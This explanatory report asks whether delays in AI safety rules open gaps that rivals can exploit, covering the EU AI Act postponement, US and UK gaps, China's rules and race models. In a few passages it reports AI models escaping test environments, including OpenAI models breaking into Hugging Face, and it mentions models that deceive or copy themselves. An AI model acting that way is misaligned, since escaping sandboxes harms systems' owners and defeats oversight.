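# Do delays in AI safety rules create gaps that rivals and adversaries can exploit?

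## What the claim says and what would prove it

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that require companies to test their AI systems, secure them, report on them or, in a few proposals, withhold them from release. Many of these rules are late. Policymakers and researchers commonly argue that this delay is dangerous, because each year without credible safeguards widens gaps that rival states, criminals or competing firms can exploit. Others argue that safety rules slow down the country that adopts them and let its rivals take the lead.

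Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* (2026) warns that if the United States does not write the rules on AI, "authoritarian regimes and adversaries may do it." Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (April 2026) makes a fuller version of the argument. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had just built Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from general release, let a few operators of critical infrastructure use it, and set aside $100 million to help them repair the weaknesses it could exploit. The article objects that Anthropic took these steps by choice. No regulator had the authority to require them, and no government could have stopped a company that chose otherwise.

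The worry is bipartisan. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who did so under President Biden, made the case together in the New York Times in May 2026. On the right, the America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* calls for keeping advanced AI from adversaries, "whether sold willingly or stolen because of insufficient security."

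President Trump made the opposite view official in December 2025 with the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He declared that the country is in a race with adversaries and that, to win it, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and tries to refute it.

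Security professionals are split as well. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom serve or have served in the US government. On speed versus safety in AI development, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. They saw slow response, missing legal frameworks and poor coordination, rather than technical shortfalls, as the main gaps in the country's defenses. The survey is useful evidence of what practitioners believe, though it was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. It does not show that an adversary has gained from the law being behind.

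Much of the public argument offers less than that. Montel (2026), a field chief technology officer at the security vendor Tenable, wrote in the TechRadar column *How AI innovation is outpacing regulation* that attackers will "exploit every delay" in regulation. The column gives no example of an attacker exploiting a missing rule. Montel correctly notes that criminals use AI to write convincing phishing messages, but gives no reason to think a law would have stopped them. Scholarly versions of the argument can also offer little evidence. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) relies partly on analogies with aviation and medicines. It also calls the damage from absent regulation "immeasurable", which would make it hard to show that a gap grows from year to year.

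Two related claims are often expressed in the same words. The first concerns public bodies that are slow to adopt AI for their own defense, which was the quoted delay in an SC Media piece on how "deferral compounds risk". The remedy there is to adopt more AI sooner, which may not require any safety rule. The second concerns harm at home. Axios lists voters without reliable information, children exposed to online abuse and a confusing patchwork of state laws. Late rules may well cause all of these, but they can happen without a rival or an adversary.

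### Terms

*Regulatory delay* here means time during which a safety rule is unwritten, postponed, blocked or not yet enforceable. It takes four forms.

The simplest form of delay is having no law. Bills in the US Congress on the most capable models, including the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, had repeatedly stalled in committee as of April 2026. In the second form, a legislature passes a law and then postpones its dates. The European Union has done this for high-risk systems (AI in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or critical infrastructure). When the postponement was still a proposal, GRC Report's *When AI Moves Faster Than Governance* called it a "regulatory pause in the middle of accelerating adoption."

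The third form is a blocked law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a built-in "kill switch" and let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Trump's December order targets laws that states have already passed. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Congress could go further through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one such plan, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

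In the fourth form, the law is in force but lacks standards or enforcers. In April 2026, the EU's AI Act already bound makers of general-purpose models, but Just Security pointed out that enforcement would not begin until August and that neither the Act nor its compliance guidance specified how much a company must reduce a risk or how. The August date has passed, but that does not resolve the second complaint, which is about what the rules leave unspecified.

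A law can be weak without being late. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes developers report on how they guard against catastrophes (50 deaths, or more than a billion dollars in damage) but gives no official the power to halt a release. Even if that is inadequate, the law is on time, so its weakness should not count as evidence that delay creates gaps.

A *credible safeguard* is a protective measure that works, that outsiders can check, and that someone must keep in place. Anthropic's handling of Mythos did fairly well on the first count, although reports soon emerged that unauthorized users had gained access. On the second, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the survey of practitioners found that the US government cannot verify what the leading AI companies claim. It fails on the third because Anthropic could have changed its mind the next day. The executive order that Trump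 signed in June 2026 does not change this, since Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described its oversight framework as "voluntary".

A *competitive gap* means falling behind rival countries or firms in capability, market share or influence over rules. A *security gap* is a weakness that a hostile state, criminal or other attacker can use. The Axios line about who writes the rules concerns a competitive gap, and Montel's column concerns a security gap. The two need separate treatment because one event can narrow one and widen the other. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The company concluded that it had to switch them off for everybody, and public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later. If the models were dangerous, the shutdown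 closed a security gap for those 18 days, but it also took two of the most capable American models off the world market, which could widen the competitive gap.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) treats this as the starting point for any attempt at control.

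### Four links

For the claim to be true of a particular rule, four things must hold together.

1. **The rule is late.** This needs a named rule and a date by which it should have applied. The date could be the law's own deadline, or the moment when the danger appeared, and the two can disagree. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, so in one sense it was early. Its chapter on general-purpose models came only after ChatGPT had made the need obvious.

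2. **The missing rule would have changed what developers or attackers did.** This is a question about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the rule been in force on time. The link breaks if companies already do what the rule would demand, or if the attackers sit beyond the law's reach. It can also break if a government gets to the same place by other means. As Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out, the United States has no standard process for judging the risks of a frontier model. It took two of them offline all the same, at the end of a 24-hour scramble.

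3. **Its absence leaves a weakness that lasts or grows.** A flaw that next month's software update repairs does not widen with the years. Published weights are the clearest case on the other side, since no later law can unpublish them.

4. **A rival or adversary can use that weakness.** Using it takes access, skill and often a great deal of computing hardware. For a competitive gap there is a further condition, which is that the rival must come out ahead. If every country lacks the same rule, all of them may be more exposed, but none has lost ground to the others.

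In an invented case, a country plans to require AI companies to keep their model weights on machines cut off from the internet. The rule is due in January, but the legislature puts it off for a year, and in June a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a leading model. The theft alone doesn't prove that the delay did the damage. If the company was following the draft rule anyway and the thief was an engineer with a pass to the room, the second link fails, because the theft would have happened under the law as well. The third link fails if the company retires the stolen model in August and equally good models are free to download by then. The fourth fails if the thieves lack the chips to run the model. And if the January date was only a campaigner's wish, which no legislature had ever adopted, it is hard to say that the rule was late at all.

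A claim like this, which requires four steps to all be true, is less likely than it seems. If each step has an 80% chance of being true and the steps are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). The opposite claim, that safety rules make a country lose its lead, also depends on several steps, so the same reasoning applies to it.

### Why the evidence is hard to get

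There is no agreed measure of adequate AI regulation. The well-known indexes of AI governance mostly count things like laws passed, strategies published and mentions in parliament. These counts rise even when a new law is useless. Bank regulators turned the vague aim of keeping banks safe into capital ratios that an auditor can check. Nobody has done this for AI, so there is no standard way to measure whether "the gap is widening." Outcomes would be the best measure, but they are hard to use because success often means that a disaster didn't happen.

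There are few cases to compare. According to Just Security, only two American jurisdictions, California and New York, put enforceable duties on frontier developers, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Comparing California with Texas would not help much, since a company serves both states with the same model, built under the stricter state's rules. State laws are more informative on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and content labels. A researcher quoted in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* sees these laws as a way to find out which solutions other states might copy. Preemption would end many of those experiments.

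Rules that arrived early would make the best comparison, but they are even rarer. In ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan gave one example. The Biden administration spent 2021 and 2022 putting export controls on advanced chips in place, and ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. Buchanan said he was proud to have acted "before the whole world woke up," though he was describing his own work.

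Secrecy also makes the claim harder to test, because victims of an attack and the governments that investigate it have reasons to keep quiet. Rasser notes that the technical grounds for the June shutdown remain unclear, and that it is also unclear whether any third party had validated them. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Even when organizations do publish, their accounts are hard to compare. In July and August 2026, several disclosed that AI models had broken out of test environments and acted on real systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that three of these reports varied greatly in detail and rigor, which led them to ask what a standard disclosure form should look like. Secrecy hides successful attacks, which would make delay look more harmful, but it also hides failed attacks and whatever stopped them.

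The last difficulty is that companies voluntarily do some of what a law would require. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it did roughly what a strict law might have ordered, so the missing law may have done very little harm for that model in that month. A researcher who looked only at Anthropic could conclude that delay is harmless. CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, forecasts that companies' voluntary commitments to share information with the government, which already face hurdles, will probably prove insufficient as the disadvantages of openness grow for them. This suggests that the harm from a missing rule should appear first at the least careful developer, which is also likely to publish the least.

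## How long AI safety rules have been delayed

The first of the four links, that the rule is late, can be checked with dates. The EU wrote deadlines into law and then moved them. The United States and Britain never set any, so choosing when to start counting their delays is a judgment. The table counts from the day the government withdrew or promised a rule.

| Rule | Form of delay | First date | Later date | Length |
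|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | Passed, then postponed | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| EU, high-risk AI inside products | Passed, then postponed | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| EU, general-purpose models | In force without enforcement | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 12 months, now over |
| US, federal law on frontier models | No law | Reporting duty withdrawn January 2025 | None | Over 22 months so far |
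| US, state AI laws | Threatened with blocking | Varies by state | Up to courts and Congress | None from the threat alone |
| Britain, most powerful models | No law | Bill promised July 2024 | Not fixed | At least a year from June 2025 |
| China, public generative AI services | Not late | 15 August 2023 | In force | None |

### The European postponement

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that supply high-risk systems, which must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and make their systems accurate and secure. For stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, these duties were due on 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, had a year longer.

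On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to push both dates back. It wanted the duties to start once technical standards and other aids were available, with a maximum delay of 16 months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The governments approved it on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change law, took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun.

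The official reason for the delay is that the standards were not ready. A harmonised standard turns a vague legal duty, such as being "robust", into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has accepted a standard, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the law, and the burden of proving otherwise falls on them. Without a standard, a company has to decide for itself what the law requires and be ready to defend its interpretation.

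The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) gives the deadline as August 2025, but the bodies' own slides, in *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), give April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and the Commission set a new one of August 2026, the same month companies were supposed to start complying. By September 2025, almost a year before that date, the timetable was already unworkable because the bodies expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026.

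The slides attribute the delays to the difficulty of the subject, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency steps the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote, with any comments on it held for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the July 2026 publication of the first standard, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October. This standard covers one of the ten areas the Commission had asked for, and the one on cybersecurity, another of the ten, was still unpublished in July.

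The Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, as Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. Member states were supposed to name a single contact point for enforcement by August 2025. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

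Politics also played a part, though how large a part is unclear. In the summer of 2025 the Commission still promised to keep to the timetable. Industry groups on both sides of the Atlantic then pressed for a delay, and the US government spent months urging the EU to loosen its rules. Andrews reports that some EU lawmakers questioned how much the large technology companies had influenced the proposal. The missed deadlines came before the proposal, which supports the official account. But harmonised standards are voluntary, and a company can comply without them, though at greater cost and with less certainty. In the amending law, the EU cites higher costs and challenges that "jeopardise" the duties, but does not claim that compliance is impossible. It chose a delay that would spare companies the extra cost. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, objected that the proposal itself added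 to the uncertainty, because for months nobody knew which dates would hold.

The delay will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. The Act exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin, until its maker significantly changes the design. The amending law moved that cut-off along with the start date. It also makes clear that a maker who sells one unit before the cut-off can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but for other systems the exemption has no end date. A software company that redesigns its product every year will soon lose the exemption, while the maker of a hospital device with a ten-year life may keep it for most of that time.

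### What Europe did not postpone

The amending law did not change the duties that matter most for frontier AI, which are those on general-purpose models. They have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control over the AI.

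For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these AI Act obligations. This gap was part of the Act's original design and closed on schedule on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, can now demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office still prefers to begin with talks.

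The AI Office has used the mildest of these powers, formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. That capacity is still limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts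 Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

In July 2026, weeks before the planned year without enforcement ended, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI was already legally required to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so. With earlier enforcement powers, the Commission might have learned of the break-in sooner, but there is much less reason to think those powers would have prevented it.

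Other parts of the Act also went ahead, so the EU has delayed only some of its AI rules. Since August, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The amending law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and this ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

### Whether the postponed duties concern national security

Delays in AI safety rules mostly do not create gaps that rivals and adversaries can exploit. The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so its high-risk duties can affect security only through civilian systems. Many of the postponed rules concern fairness to individuals. A biased hiring tool, for example, can seriously harm the people it rejects, but a foreign intelligence service would probably gain little from it.

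The National Law Review lists law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the postponed areas. In the amending law, the European Union lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the duties address. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand both inputs designed to make a model go wrong and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from.

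Suppose that in March 2027 an electricity company buys an AI system that disconnects overloaded power lines. The vendor would have had to show that the system could withstand attacks under the old timetable, but it no longer has to, and it can keep selling the same design after December 2027. If an attacker learns how to trick the system into disconnecting healthy lines, the postponement has contributed to a security gap.

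Other laws cover part of this. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires operators of power, water and transport networks to manage their cybersecurity risks, so a careful operator should ask the vendor these questions anyway. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, would help more. Under the amending law, a high-risk system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity duties. The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but its security requirements start only on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's postponed duties. During the 16-month delay, neither act will require the vendor to make the system withstand attack.

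The delay will therefore probably harm security only slightly, mainly in infrastructure, policing and border control. It is too early to observe this harm. Only four months of the 16-month delay have passed, and many of the systems would have been exempt anyway because they were already on the market.

### The United States

Congress has come closer to blocking AI rules than to passing them. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and it never became law. If it had, it would have been by far the longest delay in the table.

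President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 pursues a similar aim with weaker tools. Besides the task force and the threat to broadband money, the text in the Federal Register gives the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It tells federal agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. It also tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules. White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress, but the bill must not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI.

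The order does not require AI companies to make their models safer. It also cannot repeal a state law, since that takes a court or Congress. California's law on frontier models took effect as planned, three weeks after Trump signed the order. The order could still delay rules by discouraging states from passing them, but that effect is hard to separate from the states' own hesitation. The only state law the order singles out is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Months before the order was signed, Colorado's legislature had already postponed the ban from February to June 2026.

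The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI models. The delay is best measured from January 2025, when President Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Biden had used emergency industrial powers to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. This was a modest requirement, and a president could cancel it with a signature. The country has had no equivalent requirement for more than 22 months.

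Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by September. Any that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to surveys cited in the Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. Their win may change which bills advance, but the president can still veto any that pass.

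### Britain and China

Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It planned to require companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute, which tests them by voluntary agreement. In June 2025 ministers delayed the bill by at least a year to write a broader one that also covered copyright. A bill of that size usually takes most of a year to pass both Houses, so the delay made it unlikely that a law would be in force before 2027. The practical loss is smaller than the lack of a statute suggests, because the institute was already testing models, but Britain has no power to compel a company that refuses.

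China moved much faster than the EU. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect four months later, on 15 August. In the EU, 80 months will pass between the Commission's first proposal in April 2021 and the new start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Chinese regulator did soften its rules before they took effect. The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve it.

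The Measures are binding, but only a small part of them concerns preventing catastrophes. They forbid content that incites subversion of the state or harms national unity, and they require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

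A technical document from February 2024 sets out what the assessment involves and lists 31 risks, most of them about political content, discrimination, commercial violations and individual rights. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The document also tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or could help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

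The Measures also do not apply to models that developers do not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can build a dangerous model and use it internally without triggering them. China was early to regulate what chatbots may tell the public, but the 2023 rules require very little on the dangers that worry most Western advocates of frontier regulation. It would be a mistake to count these rules as a safeguard that the United States lacks.

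### What can change in sixteen months

A delay of a given length matters more when the technology is changing quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. Sixteen months is 16/12 of a year, so over the EU's postponement the cost would fall by a factor of

13^(16/12) ≈ 31.

A task that cost $31,000 to do with AI in August 2026 would cost about $1,000 in December 2027. The EU postponed its rules for AI inside products by 12 months, and over that time the cost would fall by a factor of 13.

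The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. The 16-month factor would be about 345 instead of 31 if the cost fell 80-fold a year, and a little over 4 if it fell only 3-fold.

If prices fall roughly 13-fold a year, a capability that only a few well-funded groups can afford at the start of a delay may be affordable to many more by the end. A standard based on 2025 systems could also be out of date by the time it applies.

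The calculation does not show that risk rises 31-fold, because AI is often only part of what an attack costs. If an operation costs $100,000, including $10,000 for AI, a 31-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total to about $90,300, a saving of less than 10 percent. The rest pays for people, access and equipment, which do not get cheaper at the same rate. Defenders also benefit from the lower price, for example when they use AI to search their own software for flaws.

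The price would have fallen just as fast if the EU had kept to its original dates, because the postponed duties require suppliers of high-risk systems to make them safer and do not make AI more expensive for attackers. The figure of 31 illustrates how much conditions can change while a rule is delayed. To estimate the harm from the delay, one would also have to know which attacks the rule would have stopped.

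## Why governments wait, and when waiting pays

Lobbying aside, governments have two main reasons to postpone an AI safety rule. They may expect to write a better rule once they know more, or they may fear that rivals will overtake them if they regulate first. Either reason can justify a delay under the right conditions.

### Waiting to learn

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that a government can easily steer a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. In his words, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the harm is clear, companies and their customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge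 thought governments could manage it by acting early with rules that can adapt to new evidence.

The EU's AI Act shows why a government might prefer to wait. If the EU had finished it before ChatGPT's release, the law would probably have had no chapter on general-purpose models. An early rule can also regulate the wrong thing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas on AI governance, notes that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace went too far. Maas doubts that banning AI techniques would work, because many have both harmless and harmful uses. He would regulate systems' capabilities, which is hard to do before anyone has seen them.

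Economists argue that if a decision is hard to reverse and its results are uncertain, the ability to put it off is valuable in itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models when companies should adopt AI, summarises this literature and its limits. Waiting counts as an option in this sense only if the decision-maker can act later, faces limited losses in the meantime and has a meaningful decision to make at the end. A government that shelves a bill without a date for returning to it doesn't meet the last condition. If a disaster could happen during the delay, it may not meet the second either.

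Postponing a rule also does not stop companies from developing the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, when time passes and the technology stays at the same scale, from learning by doing, when companies expand it and everyone sees what happens. Learning by waiting delays the benefits, while learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can take back. A government that postpones a rule while companies keep releasing stronger models is mostly learning by doing.

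Companies also learn about their technology before the government does. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a company always knows at least as much about it as the regulator, which is realistic for AI. Unless companies must report what they find, a government could wait 16 months and learn very little. The rule it then writes may also be out of date. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the "pacing problem", in which the way legal institutions are built makes them slower than the technologies they regulate. Waiting gives a legislature newer information to start from but does not speed up its work.

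### A test for waiting

A rough calculation can show when a delay is worthwhile. Waiting for a time *T* pays if

*V* + *kT* > *e* · *L* · *H*.

The left side is the benefit of delay. *V* is the value of a better-informed rule, *k* is the yearly compliance cost that companies avoid, and *T* is the length of the delay in years. The right side is the expected loss from delay. *H* is the number of harmful events the government expects during the delay, *L* is the loss from each, and *e* is the share of the harm that the rule would have prevented.

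As an invented example, suppose a government postpones a rule for 16 months. It thinks a better-informed rule would be worth €100 million, and complying with the current draft would cost companies €50 million a year, or about €67 million over the 16 months. The delay therefore gains about €167 million. The government also expects 0.5 harmful events in that time (a 50 percent chance of one, say), each costing €2 billion, so the expected loss without any rule is €1 billion.

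If the rule would have prevented 10 percent of that loss, the delay costs €100 million and waiting pays. At 30 percent, the delay costs €300 million and waiting does not pay. The break-even point is about 17 percent. Officials rarely know how effective a rule would be, but they may be able to judge whether it would have changed what developers or attackers did enough to prevent more than a sixth of the harm.

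How long a government should wait depends on the same numbers. If harmful events occur at a steady rate, a rule that prevents 30 percent of the harm is worth €225 million a year and costs companies €50 million. Delay therefore loses €175 million a year, which cancels the €100 million gain from better information after about seven months. If the rule prevents only 10 percent of the harm, this takes four years. The seven-month figure is generous, since it assumes that the government learns everything it needs in that time.

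The rate of harm may also rise as AI becomes cheaper and more capable. If the government should have expected one harmful event instead of 0.5 during the 16 months, waiting does not pay even for the rule that prevents 10 percent of the harm, because the delay then costs €200 million.

Supporters of delay can easily overstate *V*. If a legislature could pass the rule now and amend it in 16 months, waiting saves only the cost of the amendment and the losses from the worse rule until then. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* also describes a third choice for companies, which is to run a small trial and decide on the full investment later. A government can do something similar by requiring companies to report incidents while it works on the main rule. If the reporting cost €6 million a year, or €8 million over the 16 months, it would pay for itself by preventing 0.8 percent of the expected loss, before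 counting the value of what the government learned.

The test adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. Companies save the €67 million in compliance costs, while the victims of an attack or accident bear most of the losses. A government may reasonably give the victims' losses more weight.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The test is least useful for catastrophes. Suppose an event would cost €100 billion and has a 1 in 50 chance of happening during the delay. The expected loss is €2 billion, so a rule that prevents a tenth of it is worth €200 million, and waiting fails the test. If the chance is 1 in 500, the same rule is worth €20 million and waiting passes easily. For most AI dangers, nobody can currently tell whether the chance is closer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 500. The answer then depends on how much a government is willing to pay to avoid a loss it could not recover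 from.

A late rule may also prevent less harm than an early one. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that if harm spreads quickly through a connected system, the case for strong intervention can weaken over time, even as the government learns more. It draws a comparison with pandemics, where lockdowns and border closures work much better before a disease has spread, when officials know the least about it. Published model weights are the closest equivalent in AI.

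Bad rules can last too, partly because companies that have already paid to comply may defend a rule that keeps out new competitors. But recent AI rules have been easier to undo than the technology, as the American reporting duty and the EU's original deadlines show. Delays can also have permanent effects, such as the EU's open-ended exemption for systems already on the market.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose dealing with uncertainty by limiting how fast a technology can grow. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A company decides in each period how far to scale it up, and can never scale it back down. The company wants to expand more than society would like, because it gains more from success or bears less of the harm. In each period, the regulator caps the scale at the level it would choose itself given what it knows at that point, so the cap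 changes as evidence comes in.

They prove that this policy guarantees society the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns. A company that stays below the cap does so to keep the option of stopping later, and society also benefits from that caution. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports a similar policy, with quotas that change with the regulator's beliefs, and finds that policies designed without the worst case in mind can perform extremely badly.

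Both results favour starting with an adjustable rule over waiting for the perfect one. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has only one company, which cannot evade the regulator's cap, and a country with foreign rivals is in a harder position than that regulator.

### Fear of moving first

According to Abiri, the argument for sacrificing safety rules to win a race rests on three premises: that a lead won through speed will last, that safety rules slow a country down substantially, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the safeguards. Researchers can use game theory to work out what follows if these premises are true, but not to test them.

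*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between AI developers for a large final prize. Safe developers pay a cost in every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip that cost and move at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have earned. A third type starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. The model follows 100 developers, who tend to imitate whoever is earning the most.

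The important case is a short race, in which the prize is so large that the cost of safety and the income along the way hardly matter. Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round at normal speed. Two safe developers share it and earn 50 each. Two unsafe developers get there *s* times faster, so each earns 50*s* if it avoids disaster, or 50*s*(1 − *p*) on average. Both are better off safe when 50 is greater than 50*s*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to

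*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

That does not mean they will choose to be safe. An unsafe developer who faces a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 100*s*(1 − *p*) on average, and the safe one gets nothing. Safety spreads through the population only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer's earnings against the two kinds of rival add up to 50, and an unsafe developer's add up to 150*s*(1 − *p*). Safety therefore wins when

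*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Regulation helps between these two thresholds, where developers drift toward cutting corners even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds are disaster risks of 33 percent and 78 percent. The table shows average earnings per round at that speed for one risk below this range, one inside it and one above it.

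| Disaster risk if unsafe | Each, both safe | Each, both unsafe | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Effect of a safety rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Lowers earnings |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Raises earnings |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Little, since safety spreads anyway |

When the risk is 60 percent, a developer earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does: 60 instead of 50 if the rival is safe, and 30 instead of nothing if the rival also cuts corners. Both therefore cut corners, and each earns 30. A rule that binds both would raise their earnings to 50 each, but a rule that binds only one would leave that developer with nothing, which is what governments fear about moving first.

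Adding developers makes the problem worse because it raises the chance that at least one cuts corners and wins. With five developers, regulation helps at any risk between 33 and 94 percent.

In long races, by contrast, income from ordinary products matters more than the distant prize, and speed stops being important. In the paper's main example, the market is worth 4 per round and safety costs 1. If nobody ever catches unsafe developers, universal safety becomes better for developers at a 50 percent risk under the paper's formulas. But safe behaviour can take hold from a risk of 25 percent, because developers who copy their rivals punish corner-cutting. Between those figures, Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking.

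### What the race models assume

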